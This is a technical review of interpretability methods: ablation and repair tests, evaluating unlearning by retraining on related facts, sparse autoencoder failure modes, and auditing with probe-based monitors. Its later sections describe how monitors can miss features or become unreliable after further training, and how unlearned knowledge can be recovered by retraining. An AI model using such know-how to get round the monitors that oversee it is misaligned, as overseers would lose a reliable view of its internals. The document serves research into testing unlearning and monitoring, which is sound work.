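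Adding a signal can reveal a copy that removal misses. The *Dead Salmons* paper gives an example in which two units, A and B, both copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting either unit alone to 0 doesn't change the output. But when X is 0, setting A to 1 changes the output to 1, which shows that A is connected to it. The same test works for B.

Freezing components can show whether a recovery depends on their response. Gong and colleagues found that holding the backup heads in GPT-2 small at their normal outputs reduced the repair after the name movers were removed. If freezing has no effect, a separate test is needed to show that the method could have detected one. When Kousar and Zia froze the input-dependent parameters of single blocks in their classifier, accuracy fell by at most 0.23 points. They then ran the same code on a small language model copying random tokens,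 a task that needs those parameters. Accuracy fell from 19% to 0, so the small effect in the classifier was not due to a failure of the method.

Every repair also needs testing on inputs without the feature, as the absolute-value experiment by Samanta and colleagues showed. This matters most for rare features. If a feature is present on 1% of tokens, and a restored output detects 90% of those but also falsely flags 5% of the others, only about 15% of the flagged tokens will have the feature.

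### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Facts stored in the weights need a different test, because the answer is not in the prompt. Deeb and Roger define complete removal by imagining that the fact had been different. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has completely removed this date, training and unlearning should have been just as likely to produce the same final weights if the training data had said 1949.

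We can't directly check whether an unlearned model still stores the facts it was trained to forget, so Deeb and Roger retrain it on some of those facts and test it on the others. The facts have to be independent, so that learning one doesn't help the model guess another. If the model then recovers the held-out facts, they must still have been in its weights after unlearning. The method works because unlearning often suppresses a whole group of facts in the same way, and retraining on part of the group can undo the suppression for the rest.

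In their main experiments, they unlearned facts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, retrained it on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. They measured

recovery rate = held-out accuracy of the unlearned model / held-out accuracy of the original model,

with both models retrained in the same way. For facts from pretraining, such as the years of historical events, the rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods they tested.

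Deeb and Roger then taught the model random birth years for invented people and made it forget them. Because the years were random, knowing some of them could not help a model work out the others. A model that had never learned the birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Some of the difference is probably luck, since they report the best result across several learning rates and stopping points.

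With two of the methods, the recovery rate for the birth years was below 35%. This rate includes lucky guesses, so almost nothing may have been recovered. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, a 35% recovery rate would mean about 34% correct answers, barely more than the score of the model that never learned the birth years. Facts learned in a brief round of extra training therefore seem easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining, and tests that use such facts may overstate how well unlearning works.

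Deeb and Roger also built a case where they knew the facts were still present. They taught the model the birth years while keeping the second half of its layers frozen, so the facts had to be in the first half. They then froze the first half and trained only the second to hide the facts. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birth years raised it to 83%. Retraining did not bring back all the hidden facts, so incomplete recovery does not prove that some were lost. The test could fail altogether if training hid each fact through a separate mechanism, because undoing one would not help recover the others.

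### Comparing with a model that never learned the topic

Researchers often measure how quickly an unlearned model relearns a topic, but that speed means little without a comparison. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide one by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter searched for keywords and removed 8.42% of the documents from the main training stage.

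The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a few hundred steps or fewer usually undo protections added after a model has been trained. If an unlearned model regains knowledge in 100 steps that a filtered model needs thousands of steps to learn, most of that knowledge was probably still in the unlearned model's weights.

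However, some topics are quick to learn from scratch. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model whose training data had almost no Rust, a programming language. At first, 17.6% of its Rust programs compiled, compared with 44.7% for a model trained on unfiltered data. After 500 million tokens of unfiltered text, the rates were 37.4% and 41.1%. Someone who didn't know the filtered model's history could easily mistake this rapid gain for the return of hidden knowledge.

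The final score also can't show when a model learned something. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compared models that had seen data on viral proteins from the start, only later, or not at all. After the same further training, the model that had seen the data late scored within 0.001 of the model that had seen it from the start. Only the speed of learning could distinguish relearning from first-time learning.

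*Lost but not erased* (2026) measures this speed in speech models that learned one language and then switched to another. The researchers retrained these models on the first language and counted the steps needed to reach a fixed accuracy, then did the same with models that had never been trained on that language. To find where the advantage from earlier training was stored, they swapped layers between the two kinds of model and froze most of the rest.

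Such comparisons also have to match the number of training steps. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reexamined the claim that text closer to the forgotten topic restores more of it. The earlier tests trained for a fixed number of passes through each dataset, so models trained on larger datasets got more updates. When the researchers compared results at the same number of steps, moderately related text began to restore more than closely related text after two steps. They suspect that similar sentence structure matters more than a similar topic.

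Filtered models are an imperfect baseline because a keyword filter misses some relevant documents and removes harmless ones that might have made relearning easier. It is best to retrain the unlearned, filtered and original models on the same text and test them on facts that the text does not contain.

### A proposed test for French in Pythia

The following proposed protocol uses the French neuron from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. In the largest Pythia model the study tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, setting that neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%. The protocol would test whether this model has other French neurons, depends little on French at that layer, or compensates in later layers.

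1. **Collect the text.** Take 3,000 French passages and 3,000 in Spanish, Italian or English, using translations of the same documents so that the topics match. Use a third to choose neurons, a third to train probes and a third for testing, and keep all translations of a document in the same third. Read the activations only at digits and punctuation marks, with each mark equally common in French and in the other languages. The mark itself then doesn't reveal the language, so the model must have brought that information from earlier words.

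2. **Fix the terms in advance.** Use a linear probe as the main decoder and a probe with ten hidden units as a check. Add noise equal to 0%, 1%, 10% and 100% of each activation's standard deviation. Count French as recoverable if the linear probe reaches an AUROC of 0.9 with 10% noise. With 1,000 test passages in each class, guessing would give a score between 0.475 and 0.525 about 95% of the time.

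3. **Measure the baselines.** Train probes on the intact model before the French neuron's layer, just after it and at every later layer. Repeat this on 20 copies with the original embeddings but random layers, and with random labels for each kind of mark. The random copies may score well, since even random attention brings in something from earlier French words. If they do, a score from the ablated model counts as evidence of a learned feature only if it is higher than theirs.

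4. **Remove the feature in stages.** Set the French neuron to its average value on text in other languages. Then do the same with the 4, 16, 64 and 256 neurons that best indicate French, and finally remove the French direction from the stream. Compare each ablation with ten shuffled and ten sign-flipped disturbances of the same size. Measure the loss on French and on the other languages separately.

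5. **Look for what survived.** Train new probes just after each ablation. If they still detect French, test them on French against Spanish and Italian alone, which probably share more neurons with French than English does. Growing confusion between these languages would point to the remains of a distributed code, and an even score would point to copies. If the probe already worked before the French neuron's layer, earlier components had written the feature too.

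6. **Look for repair.** If the score falls and then rises again in later layers, repeat the ablation with all later components held at their outputs from the intact model. If French still returns, those components were already writing it before the ablation. If it doesn't, they were responding to the ablation. In a separate run, stop the punctuation marks from attending to earlier words in all later layers. If this also prevents the recovery, the model was getting the language from those words again.

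7. **Test the readout.** If probes still detect French but the loss on French text has risen, add a fixed multiple of the neuron's output vector to every input, and choose the multiple on the training passages. If the loss on French recovers while the loss on Spanish and Italian stays the same, the ablation had mainly shifted a threshold.

The protocol never trains the model, so a recovered feature can't come from retraining. If every probe still does no better than the random copies after step 4, usable information has been lost for the decoders, layers and noise levels tested.

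The three explanations for the 0.2% figure predict different results. If the model has many French neurons, removing one should hardly change the probe's score, but removing larger groups should do damage that grows much faster than the number of neurons removed. If the model depends little on French at that layer, even removing the whole direction should do no more damage than the shuffled disturbances. If later layers compensate, removing the single neuron should do well over 0.2% damage once those layers are frozen.

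## What recoverability means for interpreting models

The proposed test for French starts with a named feature and labeled examples of it. Researchers have neither for most of a model's features, so they need a way to find features that nobody has named. They also want to explain a model's behavior, compare models, and check or edit what a model has learned. Distributed and hidden features complicate each of these tasks differently.

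### Finding features nobody has named

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a list of directions. For an activation vector h, it computes

z = ReLU(Uh + b) and ĥ = Dz + c

where ĥ is the reconstruction. The numbers in z are called latents, and each one scales a column of D, which is a direction in the model's activation space. The full set of directions is called the dictionary, and it usually has many more entries than h has dimensions. Training minimizes the average of

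‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

so the SAE has to rebuild h accurately while using few latents on each input. *Position* (2025) explains the reasoning: a whole dataset may cover very many concepts, but a single sentence contains only a few. If the model adds up feature directions as in h = Wf, researchers hope that the columns of D will match those of W.

The sparsity penalty can keep an SAE from detecting weak features. Suppose a latent's direction matches a feature of strength s exactly. If the latent's activation is z, its share of the loss is (s − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = s − λ/2, or at 0 if s is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the best activation is 0.8 for a feature of strength 1 and 0 for a feature of strength 0.1. Feature B in the network of Samanta and colleagues would be an extreme case. After its direction shrank to a length of 0.0023, representing B perfectly would lower the squared error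 on an input by at most about 0.000005.

Learning a rare feature also does little to reduce an SAE's loss, because the loss is an average over all inputs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Feature frequencies ranged from 6% down to three in a million, and about 20 features were present at a time. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but found only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them frequent ones. With these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all appearances and the rarer half for less than 1%, so a dictionary could omit that half with almost no increase in loss.

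Rarity was only one cause of the missed directions. When every feature was equally common, one design explained 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. A design called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents on each input, found 99.9% of the directions. In the test with unequal frequencies, TopK found 43%.

Some of the missed features are therefore recoverable with a better method. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) show that ordinary training learns the directions of rarer features more slowly. Their method, BeFOND, rescales the updates to correct for this. It also estimates the latents in repeated steps, so once one latent accounts for part of h, the evidence for overlapping latents falls. They prove that an encoder with one weighted sum per latent cannot in general calculate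 the right probability for a feature that partly overlaps another.

On synthetic data, BeFOND detected rare features with few misses or false alarms. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, it detected named concepts as well as a published set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) after training on about 6 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for the SAEs.

### Latents that miss part of a feature

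An SAE can find a common feature and still miss it on some inputs. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model stores "starts with S" along w₁ and "is the word *short*" along w₂, at right angles. The word "short" has both features, so its activations are w₁ + w₂. If an SAE has one latent for each feature, both must be active on this word, and the penalty is 2λ. If the second latent instead points along w₁ + w₂, the first can switch off whenever the second is active. With dictionary directions of length 1, the second latent then has the value √2, so the penalty falls to 1.41λ and the reconstruction is still exact.

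Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, and they found it in every SAE they tested on language models, including hundreds of public ones. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a latent was active on most tokens that start with S but silent on "short". A latent for the word "short" was active instead, and it contained a small part of the "starts with S" direction. Setting this latent to zero greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the word's first letter. The effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" part from the latent.

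The model itself still had the feature, since a linear probe could detect it on "short". Absorption doesn't require superposition, because it also appeared in toy data where all feature directions were at right angles. Some newer designs reduce absorption. Shi and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs, which require small parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations by themselves, lowered one measure of it from 0.49 to 0.05.

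### Reconstruction error and misleading scores

Features can also remain in the error, h − ĥ. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues cite a fit in which a dictionary of N latents leaves unexplained a share of the variance equal to

0.186 + 2.708 N^(−0.317).

The dictionary's error is 31% with 16,384 latents and still 22% with about a million. Extrapolating from the fit suggests that some error would remain however large the dictionary became. A linear map can predict part of this error from the activations, so it isn't just noise.

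A small share of the variance can also have a large effect on behavior. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that split a model's representation of a concept into two parts, one of which held 6–7% of the variance. Replacing that part with the matching part of another concept put the new concept among the model's top five answers on 59% of trials. Replacing the other part did so on only 5%. The experiment shows that a reconstruction could explain over 90% of the variance and still omit most of what affects the answer, though it did not test an SAE.

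These problems may not show up in standard scores. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, some with parts fixed at random values and others with each dictionary direction kept close to a random starting direction. The table compares the scores they highlight for these restricted SAEs and for fully trained ones.

| Test | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
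| Predicting a latent's activity from a description of it | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a named concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one attribute without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted SAEs were only partly random, because a direction that has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point can combine 0.8 of the starting direction with 0.6 of a learned one. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the share of variance explained fell to 0.58. They present the results as a criticism of the scores rather than a judgment on SAEs.

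SAEs trained on random transformers can also score well, but *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found a difference that the usual scores don't capture. Latents in later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, while most of those in random models remained tied to one or a few. Size alone can also raise a score. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that an untrained SAE matched labeled concepts increasingly well as it grew from 128 to 4,096 latents, so the paper subtracts the untrained score from the trained one.

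Tests with known answers distinguish trained models from random ones more clearly. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs for a transformer trained on records of chess games, where the state of the board is known. The best SAE scored 0.48 out of 1 for detecting properties of the board, compared with 0.11 for SAEs on a random transformer. Linear probes on the trained model scored 0.98, so the SAEs missed much of what the model represented.

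### Explaining behavior

A feature we can decode may not contribute to the behavior we want to explain. A component can also matter even if removing it alone has little effect, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small show.

Removing many apparently unimportant parts together is a stricter test. VPD, Goodfire's method for splitting a model's weights, divided a 67-million-parameter language model into 38,912 components. For each input, it marks some components as unimportant, and its training requires that any combination of these can be removed. But Shi and colleagues report that a 320-step search found combinations whose removal changed the output drastically.

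The weights that connect features can also be misleading, because a large weight between two features is weak evidence that the model uses that connection. Turner and colleagues expanded a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million direct connections between its tokens, features and outputs. The model cannot set all these connections independently, because they pass through a residual stream with only 256 dimensions. For example, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on predictions raised the loss by only 0.01 nats.

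Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claims about a feature, each of which needs different evidence.

| Level | Claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder does better than a guess that ignores the activations | A tree probe on the shrunken feature B had an AUROC of 0.72 |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder reads the feature within a stated error | Linear probes scored 0.98 for properties of a chess board |
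| 3. Identification | A method finds the feature's own direction | A TopK SAE found 99.9% of the known directions in synthetic data |
| 4. Substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations | GPT-2 small still completed sentences with the right name when researchers rebuilt its activations from known properties of the prompt |
| 5. Causal use | Changing the feature changes behavior through the claimed pathway | Turning down one latent for refusal restored a model's accuracy |
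| 6. Mechanism | The explanation predicts the results of new interventions | Connections between latents helped predict which latent would change a model's behavior |

Evidence for a higher level doesn't necessarily establish the lower ones. In the refusal example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a two-choice test. Adding harmful intent to the prompts lowered its accuracy to 48.1%, and turning down the refusal latent raised it to 93%. This is good evidence that the latent affects these answers, but it doesn't show that the latent's direction is one of the model's own features rather than a mixture of several.

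The evidence for level 6 is still preliminary. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Shi and colleagues studied groups of latents that looked alike but had different effects on the model. They asked a language model to predict which latent in each group would change the output in a given way. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the right latent's average rank was 0.457 when the language model was given only examples of text that activated each latent, and 0.381 when it was also given the later latents each one affected. The added information about connections improved the predictions, but they were still often wrong.

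### Comparing models

Researchers often compare two networks by giving them the same inputs and measuring how similar their activations are. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how similar each network's activations are for each pair of inputs, then correlates the two networks' results. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a related measure. Rotating a network's activations doesn't change either score, but packing the same features differently can change both.

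Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, derived how much packing matters. Let G and G′ be the two networks' tables of dot products between feature directions. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, RSA and the linear version of CKA both approach

Σ GᵢⱼG′ᵢⱼ / √(Σ Gᵢⱼ² × Σ G′ᵢⱼ²).

Suppose two networks each store French, question and legal in two dimensions. One puts French and question in opposite directions and legal on its own axis. The other puts French and legal in opposite directions and question on its own axis. Each table has three 1s on the diagonal and two −1s, but the −1s are in different places. The score is 3/5 = 0.6, although both networks store the same features.

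Suppose two networks have three dimensions each. One stores the features French, question and legal at right angles, and the other stores French, question and program code at right angles. They share only two of their three features, but their score is 2/3 = 0.67. Liu and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in simulations.

The effect can be severe in a large layer. For m dimensions and d features with independent random directions, the score is roughly m/(m + d). Two layers with 4,096 dimensions each and the same 40,960 features would score about 0.09. This is close to a worst case, because networks with similar designs and training may pack their features in similar ways.

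Comparing raw activations can make two networks look dissimilar even when they represent the same features. Comparing recovered features instead can solve this problem. Liu and colleagues trained pairs of networks to compress the same sparse features and then recover them. As the layers became narrower, one network's raw activations predicted the other's less well, but its recovered features still predicted the other's almost perfectly until the layers were too narrow for recovery. Sparse autoencoders trained without access to the true features restored part of the similarity.

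But an SAE can also create differences that aren't in the models. To study the effects of further training, researchers sometimes train one SAE on a model's activations from before and after that training, then look for latents that only one version uses. Shi and colleagues report that a common form of the sparsity penalty encourages such latents. In one experiment, these latents disappeared when researchers changed the penalty.

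### Auditing and editing

An auditor can't conclude that a model lacks some feature or knowledge just because a probe or latent doesn't activate. Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic test with 22 features whose directions an SAE had found almost exactly. For two of them, the matching latent never activated when the feature was present. In a deliberately degraded SAE, this happened for up to 17 features.

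Long periods of silence provide useful evidence only if the probe would catch enough of the cases. If a feature is present on a share p of inputs and the probe detects a share r of those, the chance of no alarms in N inputs is

(1 − rp)^N.

If a perfect probe flags none of 3,000 inputs, the true rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the probe catches only a tenth of the cases, that limit rises to about 1%. If it always misses a certain kind of case, the absence of flags provides no information about how common that kind is.

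Someone editing a model to suppress a feature has to deal with every carrier that matters, including copies in other layers and later layers that recompute the feature. The damage an edit causes can also be misleading.

Shi and colleagues describe a classifier that was supposed to predict people's professions from the activations of Pythia-70M but relied on gender. A person read through the 67 latents that influenced the classifier and removed 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, while removing 55 random latents had no effect. Retraining the classifier on the edited activations raised accuracy to 89.0%, close to the 91.9% of a classifier trained on balanced data. Most of the errors left after the edit therefore occurred because the original classifier no longer fitted the activations, not because information about profession was missing.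 The accuracy figures do not show whether gender could still be read from the edited activations.

Finding a feature can be easier than editing it. In image generators, SAE latents located unwanted concepts well, but turning those latents down produced visible flaws in 43–61% of images, compared with 1–2% normally. One group then used the latents only for detection and replaced the flagged parts of the activations. For one of the methods, this reduced the rate of flawed images from 57% to 16.3%.

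This supports a common reply to worries about missing features, which is that a monitor needs only a reliable readout of the feature it watches for, not a complete inventory of features. Redundancy helps because a monitor can read a single copy, whereas editing the feature requires finding every copy. Shi and colleagues review a comparison on 500 named concepts in which simple probes trained on labeled examples detected the concepts better than SAE latents did. *Position* similarly recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts but not for acting on known ones.

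The reply works best when auditors can name the feature and collect examples that resemble what the monitor will encounter. They also need to check that the probe isn't relying on something correlated with the feature. In the chess study, probes on a random transformer scored 0.89 for whether a player could still castle. Castling rights correlate with the move number and the format of the game record, so a probe could score well using those alone. A monitor that relied on such correlations would look reliable until they changed.

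Training a probe requires labeled examples, which don't exist for features that nobody has named. To find those features, auditors need a method such as an SAE to suggest candidates, and it may miss rare or weak ones.

Further training can also make a reliable monitor unreliable by weakening the copy of a feature that the monitor reads while other copies still affect the model's behavior. After each round of training, auditors can check for this by retesting the monitor on inputs where the model still shows the behavior.
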